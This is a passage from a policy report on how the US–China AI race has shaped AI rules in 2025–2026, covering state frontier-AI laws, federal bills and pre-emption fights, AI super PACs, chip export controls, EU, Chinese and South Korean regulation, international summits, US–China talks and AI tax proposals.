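| **Largest fines** | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The competitiveness objection was much weaker against SB 53 than against SB 1047 because SB 53's requirements were lighter, even though competition with China had not eased since the veto. SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models could have delayed a launch. SB 53 required labs to publish safety plans, but by 2025 the most valuable labs were already publishing plans of some kind, so the requirement added little work. A fine of $1 million is also trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions.

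Hochul's decision to follow California also fits the forecast by Lancieri and colleagues that the cost of complying with different rules would push governments towards similar ones. In New York this led to a weaker law, because the legislature's version had banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and Hochul had that ban removed.

### Trump's order and the White House framework

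Supporters of pre-emption tried again in late 2025 but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that America was racing adversaries for supremacy and that its companies needed freedom from cumbersome rules to win.

A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump used indirect means. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. The Senate had rejected much the same funding threat five months earlier. The order did not stop New York from regulating frontier labs. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and the state began registering developers under it in November 2026. Developers with more than $500 million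 in annual revenue must register by 1 January, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national AI law. The framework argued that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It proposed letting states enforce general laws, such as child protection laws, and opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

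### The bills of 2026

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and trade unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

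A Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also have overridden state AI laws. By then, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the bills to restrict frontier labs passed before the election.

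A year earlier, Congress had been debating whether to block state AI regulations without replacing them. Now negotiators in a Republican Senate were discussing a federal power to keep a model off the market. The AI race was still going on, so it evidently did not prevent legislators from writing strict rules. Their disagreement over what to do with state laws was at least as great an obstacle to passing such rules.

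### Political committees for and against regulation

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its largest donors include Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. It has substantial backing from Anthropic, but Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

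Political committees focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Their largest contest was a June Democratic primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Some attacks concerned his earlier job at the software company Palantir and the company's government contracts, which suggests that his opponents did not expect the race with China to sway Democratic voters.

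Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Opponents of AI regulation had defeated one of its best-known advocates, but the winner also favoured it. Bores's side had spent nearly twice as much as the other side, so the result does not show that money decided the election.

The networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest amount on a competitive race, to support the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

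Most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those who wanted stronger safeguards, so the results mainly reflect a bad year for Republicans. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI money controls elections. The money could influence legislators even if the candidates it supports lose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress came from fear of its political committees, and that the committees' losses have weakened that leverage. Leading the Future copied the industry's approach of building a large fund to reward allies and punish opponents. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the aims of such AI committees include punishing lawmakers who push for state rules.

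### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also gained six governorships. AI clearly mattered to voters, but much of their anger was about the effect of data centres on their own communities. On election day, voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, has named household electricity costs as one of his priorities.

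Democrats also plan bills on frontier models. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and companies to be liable when their systems act harmfully. Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, now promises responsible regulation that also fosters innovation. In 2024 she warned that SB 1047 could have a "pernicious impact" on American competitiveness, but she seems to have objected to that bill, or to a state passing it, rather than to AI rules in general.

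Trump can veto any of these bills. If every Democrat voted to override him, they would still need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even before a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, such as the defence bill, so that the president would have to veto the whole bill to block them. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, recommends avoiding a veto by passing light rules that the administration could accept.

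### Selling chips to the rival

Fear of losing the AI race has led the United States to impose stricter rules on American companies that export advanced AI chips. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of these chips to China, because a country with fewer chips can train and run fewer powerful models. The American companies lose sales as a result.

Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

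Supporters of selling Nvidia's chips to China say the sales help America win the AI race. They argue that without Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers will buy Huawei's, which will give Huawei the revenue and experience to catch up. They also say the sales will keep those developers writing software for American hardware and earn Nvidia profits it can spend on better chips. Opponents answer that China is trying to replace American chips anyway, and will use whatever it can buy in the meantime to train competing models. They consider computing power America's clearest advantage and say the sales give some of it away.

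Suppose the American lead is six months, the low end of David Sacks's estimated range. A testing rule that delays American labs by a month would reduce the lead to five months, and so would a chip shipment that speeds up Chinese labs by a month. Anyone who cares only about the size of the lead should object to both equally.

The administration warned that state safety laws would make America lose the race, yet it approved chip sales to China in the same month as its order against those laws. The two positions are consistent only if the sales hurt Huawei more than they help China's AI labs, or if the safety laws burden American labs far more than they appear to. A duty to publish a safety plan probably delays a lab by days, if at all. The case for the sales may be right, but it depends on a long-term forecast about Chinese industry, and few opponents of state laws take a similarly long view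 of delays at home. Anthropic's support for both tighter chip controls and more testing is easier to reconcile, since the company accepts some delay for safety and also tries to slow China. But this approach also depends on a forecast, that the controls will work, and smuggling has weakened them.

The cabinet is divided over controls on chip sales to China. Trump approved action three times in 2026 against companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not carried it out by 11 November, according to AI Policy Daily, which cites Axios. The secretaries of defence, state and the Treasury favoured the controls. Lutnick objected that they would "start a trade war with China", which is a commercial argument and doesn't claim that the sales would help America win the AI race. On 16 November his department issued an interim rule, and members of both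 parties now want stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

### Why federal law is still weak

Congress's record on privacy suggests that it might have passed just as little AI legislation without the race. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached a vote of the full House, in part because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger law, and China had little to do with its failure. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* reports that Wiener cited Congress's failure to pass a privacy law when OpenAI told him to leave AI to Congress. He said that if California had waited for a federal law, its residents would have had no privacy protection.

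The two causes in the privacy case have also affected AI bills. One is that Congress is slow, because many people can stop a bill, including the chairs of the committees that share responsibility for it. After the midterms, a senator proposed a select committee to speed up work on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Some incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against such a panel to protect their authority.

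The other is federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. Republicans in Congress and much of the industry want a national law mainly if it overrides state laws, while many Democrats will accept that only in return for strong national rules. *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that governors of both parties asked Congress in November to be careful about overriding the states and called for independent safety reviews of advanced models. The dispute explains why attempts to override state laws failed in 2025 and why bills that combined an override with safety rules stalled in 2026.

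Campaign money explains less of Congress's record on AI than it might seem to. Leading the Future began only in August 2025, a month after the moratorium failed and after years in which Congress had passed no safety law. Companies had lobbied and donated before then, but AI companies are divided, and some of the money now comes from people who want more regulation.

The influence of ideology is harder to separate from that of the race. Many Republicans oppose new business regulation whether or not China is involved, and Trump has cut rules in industries with no comparable race. The race may give them a better argument for a position they already held. It may matter more to politicians who would otherwise favour regulation, such as those Andreessen describes. Party loyalty does not fully explain politicians' positions either, since Republican senators voted against the moratorium and Lofgren,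 a Democrat, opposed SB 1047.

Congress can still act quickly when a measure is narrow and popular. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, and Trump signed it. The race argument did not apply to this law, because removing such images would not plausibly help China.

Slow procedure and the dispute over state powers would probably have delayed a federal safety law even without a race. The race seems to matter most at the White House, where Trump cites it when he rejects mandatory rules, and his veto is now the largest obstacle. The next two years will partly test this account. If a Democratic Congress sends Trump a safety bill, the race will not have kept legislators from acting, though it may still give him a reason to veto the bill. If Democrats fail to agree on one, the privacy precedent will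 look like a better explanation for the lack of a law than the race.

### What the state laws refute

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act show that some governments will regulate frontier labs while the labs are racing. California had the strongest reason to hold back because it has the most companies to lose, yet it acted while the president was warning that such laws would help China. The main frontier labs have stayed in the state.

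The laws are consistent with the weaker claim that competition makes rules milder. Both omit the vetoed bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, and Newsom and Hochul each had an industry to protect. The labs' decision to stay also does not show what they would do under a strict law, since these laws cost them little and would still apply if they moved to another state.

A warning about China has less force in Sacramento or Albany than in the White House, because no governor is responsible for national defence. States have more reason to fear that a company will move to Texas. The race with China could therefore hold back federal law but have little effect on state law, which is roughly the pattern so far. Slow procedure in Congress would produce the same pattern, however, because a state where one party controls the legislature and the governorship can pass a bill in a single session.

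## AI rules in Europe and China, and agreements between governments

China began regulating public chatbots in 2023, a year before the European Union (EU) passed its AI Act. It has added rules since then, while the EU has delayed some of its own. Yet opponents of AI regulation in Washington often describe China as a rival without AI rules and Europe as a warning against having too many. If Chinese labs face rules about as burdensome as those proposed for American labs, the argument that regulation would put American labs at a disadvantage is weaker.

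### What the EU delayed and what it kept

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. One part covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Companies that build or use these systems must manage the risks, keep records and have people oversee the results.

Another part of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, a level that GPT-4 probably passed in 2023, the developer must also assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it.

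In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The main changes were these:

- Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.
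- Rules for high-risk AI built into products will start in August 2028, a year later than planned.
- More small and medium-sized companies get lighter duties.
- The EU now bans AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent.
- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has a larger role in enforcement.

The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the omnibus did not suspend them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the omnibus also kept 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Office gained power to enforce them. The omnibus therefore gave more time to employers, banks and their suppliers, but not to the frontier labs.

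### Why the EU changed course

The high-risk rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline for the technical standards companies would use to comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the wish to have these standards ready first as a reason for the delay. The Commission had proposed starting the rules soon after the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed, so companies get the whole delay even if the standards arrive early. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but missing standards alone do not justify the full delay.

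Concern about competitiveness also mattered. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI lab Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems only. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes are meant to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

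In 2025 the American government also objected to the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models, and Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. But if American pressure had decided the matter, the EU would probably have weakened its obligations on general-purpose models first, since those obligations fall mainly on American labs.

Fear of losing the race to build frontier models would likewise be expected to bring relief for their developers. That fear had more influence in 2023, when France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly to protect Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. They won lighter treatment for smaller and open models, but the binding duties survived. The 2026 delay looks more like a response to unfinished standards and general worry about Europe's economy.

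The EU also has less to lose than the United States from strict rules on frontier labs, because so few of them are based there. Its record is therefore weak evidence of what the US government would do. The text of the law also doesn't determine how strictly it will be enforced. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for only four months, and it could do so gently if it is worried about American retaliation.

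### What China requires

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the chatbot's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company must also keep the chatbot from producing banned content, including anything the authorities consider a threat to state power or "core socialist values".

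A technical standard from 2024 set numerical thresholds for this. Developers must check at least 4,000 samples of their training data by hand and find no more than 4% of them unacceptable. In tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed registration.

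Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules that would require companies offering companion chatbots to remind users after two hours to take a break, and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide.

The CAC enforces its rules through the registration system and periodic campaigns. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, many unregistered or used for purposes such as faking nude images, and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Companies have a strong reason to comply, because the CAC can order an app store to remove a service without winning a court case.

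### Do these rules slow Chinese labs?

China's AI rules have delayed some launches. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after obtaining approval. Regulation did not cause all of this delay, since Baidu was still improving the model and the regulator was still writing the rules. Chinese labs must also spend staff time on censorship, which American labs do not have to carry out.

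However, the rules leave frontier development largely unrestricted. The Interim Measures exempt research and any model that a company does not offer to the public in China. A lab can therefore train a model and use it for its own research without registering it. None of the measures above requires a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control, but companies do not have to follow the framework.

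Chinese regulators also seem to weigh competitiveness. The first draft of the Interim Measures, from April 2023, would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate. After companies and legal scholars objected, the final version only required companies to take effective steps to improve the data's quality, and it added the exemption for research. The government had also planned a general AI law, but dropped it from its legislative agenda in 2025 and continued with narrower rules.

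The registration rules may even help Chinese labs at home. OpenAI and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so domestic companies do not have to compete with them there.

Chinese labs therefore do face rules, but not the particular ones that American safety advocates want. How much this difference matters depends on what an American rule would delay. A rule that required labs to test a model before release but let them use it internally in the meantime would resemble Chinese registration, which delays sales more than research. An American limit on training or internal use would affect research directly, and China has no known equivalent.

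### Is China racing to the same goal?

Official Chinese plans put more weight on using AI throughout the economy than on reaching AGI first. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for adoption, with AI agents and devices in use across 70% of the areas it covers by 2027 and 90% by 2030. President Xi Jinping has told officials to focus on applications, and in July 2025 he questioned whether every province needed to invest in AI and computing.

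China's chip policy also suggests that its government expects a long AI race. Chinese authorities have discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips in order to build up domestic suppliers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government might accept slower progress now to become self-sufficient if it expected a long race, but it would probably buy the best chips it could get if it expected the race to end within a year or two.

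Some Chinese companies have the same goal as the American labs. DeepSeek's founder has said it aims to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has said the company's aim is artificial superintelligence. Chinese companies spend far less on data centres than their American rivals, but export controls limit what they can buy, so their lower spending is weak evidence that they are less ambitious. There could also be a secret programme that public plans and speeches don't mention.

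The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders want to be strong in AI and not depend on America, but it does not show that they are sprinting towards AGI. They could start to sprint if they believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. American policy that treats the contest as a sprint could help persuade them of that.

### South Korea's law

South Korea has tried both to regulate AI and to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, such as medicine and hiring. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

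South Korea's safety duties for the most powerful models apply to those trained with at least 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, an AI company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. As in California and New York, competition did not stop the legislature from acting, but it probably helped keep the burden light.

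### From safety summits to investment summits

Governments have also tried to reach agreements with one another. In November 2023 Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. Governments continued this work at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies also made safety pledges.

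The tone changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France, and the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and national security. Days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

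The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on economic development and access to AI. More than 80 countries endorsed its voluntary declaration. This time they included the United States, though its delegation still rejected global governance of AI. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, announced plans to invest about $210 billion between them.

Competition for investment and the choice of hosts both help to explain this shift. India, for example, wanted AI to serve poorer countries, many of which care more about getting access to the technology than about the risks of frontier models. The early summits had not produced binding limits either, so the shift reduced attention to safety more than it reduced actual restraint.

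### The talks between the United States and China

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China and the United States agreed to hold an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the official text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House's wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The two sides had already held a first discussion of AI during their trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

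Neither text limits what the two countries may build. Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement is unusually direct evidence that the race affects what a government will agree to.

Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would help with a later common rule, because each government would need to trust the other's tests. Public statements do not explain who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

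Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military actions. The account by China's state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military use. On the same day, Trump told other leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

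The next session of the AI dialogue between China and the United States was due in November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published in Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have announced that a separate session took place that month.

| Agreement | What governments accepted | What others could verify |
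|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Cooperation on understanding the risks | Whether they hold meetings and publish research |
| Paris statement, 2025 | General principles for inclusive and sustainable AI | Very little, because the principles are broad |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on access and development | Whether particular projects go ahead |
| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | Whether officials meet |
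| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Setting up a line of communication | Whether the line works, but not whether a government hides an incident |
| Human involvement in major military actions, 2026, as described by Bessent | A human takes part in the decision | Almost nothing without access to each other's command systems |

An incident channel can still be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, a quick explanation might keep the victim from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. Both countries benefit from avoiding that mistake even if they keep racing, so the channel is much easier to agree on than a limit on AI development.

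The channel does little to slow the race itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals pace themselves only if each can see when the other speeds up, and the channel carries only what a government chooses to report. Governments could learn more by monitoring large data centres or letting inspectors check how labs use their chips, but neither country has agreed to this. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States instead tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

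## Proposals to tax AI firms and the competitiveness objection

In May 2026 Congress had no formal bill to tax AI, according to Bloomberg Government. By the end of October its members had introduced at least four and published a draft of another, though none had become law by December. The proposals would tax different things, including computing, sales, electricity and shares, so the warning that a tax will drive AI abroad could apply to some of them and not others.

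### What each tax would fall on

A compute tax is a charge on the computing power that companies use to train or run AI models. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht) disagrees with the Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson, whom it quotes calling the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Many economists dislike the tax because other businesses use computing to make their own products. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that the cost builds up along the supply chain. If a software company and then a hospital each add a percentage margin to their costs, patients pay more in higher prices than the government collects in tax.

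A token tax falls on the use of AI. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, and providers already count them to bill customers. In August Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to tax tokens at a rate linked to the unemployment rate, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The bill would spend the revenue on jobs in fields such as childcare, health care and construction. The businessman Mark Cuban has suggested that providers pay a federal charge per token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) instead proposes a percentage tax added to the customer's invoice, which the government of the customer's country would collect.

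A percentage tax works better than a fixed charge per token when prices are falling. One critic of Cuban's idea estimates that token prices fall about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge of one cent on a dollar's worth of tokens would start as a 1% tax and become a 200% tax a year later. Companies also define for themselves how to count tokens, which matters less under a percentage tax. Neither tax would reach a business that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, because no one bills it for tokens.

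Supporters also disagree about which users should pay. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumer chatbots and exempt business use, so that the tax does not discourage investment. Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, proposed taxing large-scale corporate use instead and sparing consumers. His version better suits the goal of discouraging companies from replacing staff with AI, but it would raise costs for American companies that compete with foreign ones.

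Other proposals would limit write-offs for data centres. Under a rule called bonus depreciation, American businesses can deduct the full price of equipment from their taxable profit in the year they buy it. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers and pays tax at 21%. Deducting the full price at once saves it $21 million. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves it $4.2 million a year, which is worth about $18.1 million today at an interest rate of 8%. Losing the faster write-off therefore raises the cost of the servers by about 3%.

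Senator Mark Warner's bill, introduced in July, would restrict this write-off for data centres. According to *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), the write-off would depend on a centre's environmental and energy design. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, who work for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), which wants higher taxes on the wealthy, object to the write-off more generally because it favours machines over people. A business that spends $500,000 on a machine can deduct the full amount at once, even if it pays in instalments over ten years, while one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years must deduct the wages as it pays them.

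Senator Ron Wyden, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would go further. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), his draft would deny data centres bonus depreciation, research credits and tax breaks for investing in poorer areas. It would also make data centre operators pay an excise tax (a tax on a particular product or activity) to fund help for workers. In his August white paper, this tax was a percentage of the operators' receipts. Representative Andrea Salinas has instead proposed an excise tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with a capacity of more than 1 megawatt. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. A 100-megawatt centre running around the clock would pay about $8.8 million a year, slightly less than under Virginia's new tax.

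A windfall profits tax falls only on profit above a normal return, which is roughly what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, so in theory the tax leaves them willing to invest. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel accept the theory but warn that such profits are hard to identify and that real revenue may be years away.

Risk complicates the theory too. Suppose investors put $100 into a lab that has a one-in-four chance of returning $400 and otherwise returns nothing. On average they break even. A 20% tax on the $300 gain lowers the average return to $85, so they no longer invest. If the government also refunded 20% of losses, the average would return to $100. A windfall tax on the winners of the AI race could therefore discourage investment in all the labs unless the government also compensated the losers.

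Governments could also take shares in AI companies. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, proposes a one-time tax that companies would pay in their own stock. According to Coy's *Everyone Wants to Tax A.I.*, Senator Bernie Sanders took up the idea after seeing an article about it. His June bill would place half the shares of the largest AI companies in a public fund, which would pay out 5% of its value each year. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay each American around $1,000 in the first year. That implies the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total, far more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so most of the value would have to come from larger technology companies.

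### Three different aims

Proposals to tax AI firms have three aims. The first is to raise revenue. Taxes on labour provide about three quarters of federal revenue, and supporters fear that this source will shrink if AI replaces workers. The second is to make companies pay for costs they impose on others, such as higher electricity bills near data centres. The third is to slow AI down, either to protect jobs or to give safety researchers more time.

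Gordon and Patel point out a tradeoff between raising revenue and slowing the use of AI. If a country's AI sales are $100 billion a year, a 10% tax that reduces sales by 5% raises $9.5 billion, while a 50% tax that reduces them by 80% raises $10 billion. The two taxes raise similar sums, but only the second slows the use of AI much.

A tax can correct a harm only if the government can measure the harm or something close to it. Utilities already meter electricity, so a charge on its use is fairly simple, though the harm depends on how strained the local grid is. The chance that a model will help someone build a weapon can't be measured this way. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a tax on excess profits could make the developers of large models contribute towards such risks. But as they acknowledge, it would charge careful and careless developers the same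 if their profits were equal. They also consider lower taxes for models that perform well on safety tests, which would reward caution but tempt companies to train for the tests. They suggest that tax revenue could also pay for the inspectors and auditors that AI regulation needs.

In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) propose a tax on AI use that would rise if AI reduced wages or jobs and become a subsidy if AI raised them. In their economic model, a fixed tax designed for AI that replaces workers does large damage if AI instead makes workers more productive, and vice versa. Only the adjustable tax helps in both cases. However, it depends on an independent body being able to tell whether AI or something else, such as a recession, caused a change in employment.

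A special tax may not be the best way to raise money either. Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, cite a study in which AI makes federal debt in 2056 lower than it would otherwise be, by 39 to 49 percentage points of national income. Debt would still reach at least 126% of national income, up from 101% today. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to a wealthy few. In that case, taxing those gains at ordinary income rates would bring debt below today's level. Gordon and Patel therefore recommend taxing income from capital more heavily, whether or not it comes from AI.

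### The argument that AI would go elsewhere

Ostertag (2026) makes the competitiveness objection in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ostertag argues that a compute tax would not slow AI worldwide but would send investment and innovation to other countries and weaken American leadership. As evidence, Ostertag notes that AI firms are already looking for data centre sites abroad, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as rivals for the investment. But Ostertag links this search to opposition to building data centres in the United States. A company that cannot get permission to build has a much stronger reason to leave than one facing a small tax.

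The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* likewise warns of harm to American productivity and competitiveness. It argues that rewriting the tax code for an economy that may never arrive is premature, but it is more open to taxing AI services when consumers buy them.

Analysts at the Tax Foundation, which favours low rates on broad tax bases, raise the objection against the Warner and Wyden bills. Leddy reports their warning that the bills would not reach foreign data centres and so could push investment overseas. They would rather tax the profits AI produces. Their colleagues Bunn and Muresianu argue in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026) that ordinary taxes will catch AI's gains when companies make profits or investors sell their shares. They add that data centres already pay property tax, which helped Loudoun County in Virginia reduce the tax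 burden on residents.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, said of AI, "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere" (Fulton, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*). He said he would rather have America at the forefront than China. On 31 August Trump wrote that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", according to Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*. Trump was attacking opposition to data centres, not a tax bill, but Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC expected the post to make Republicans in Congress hesitate to tax AI.

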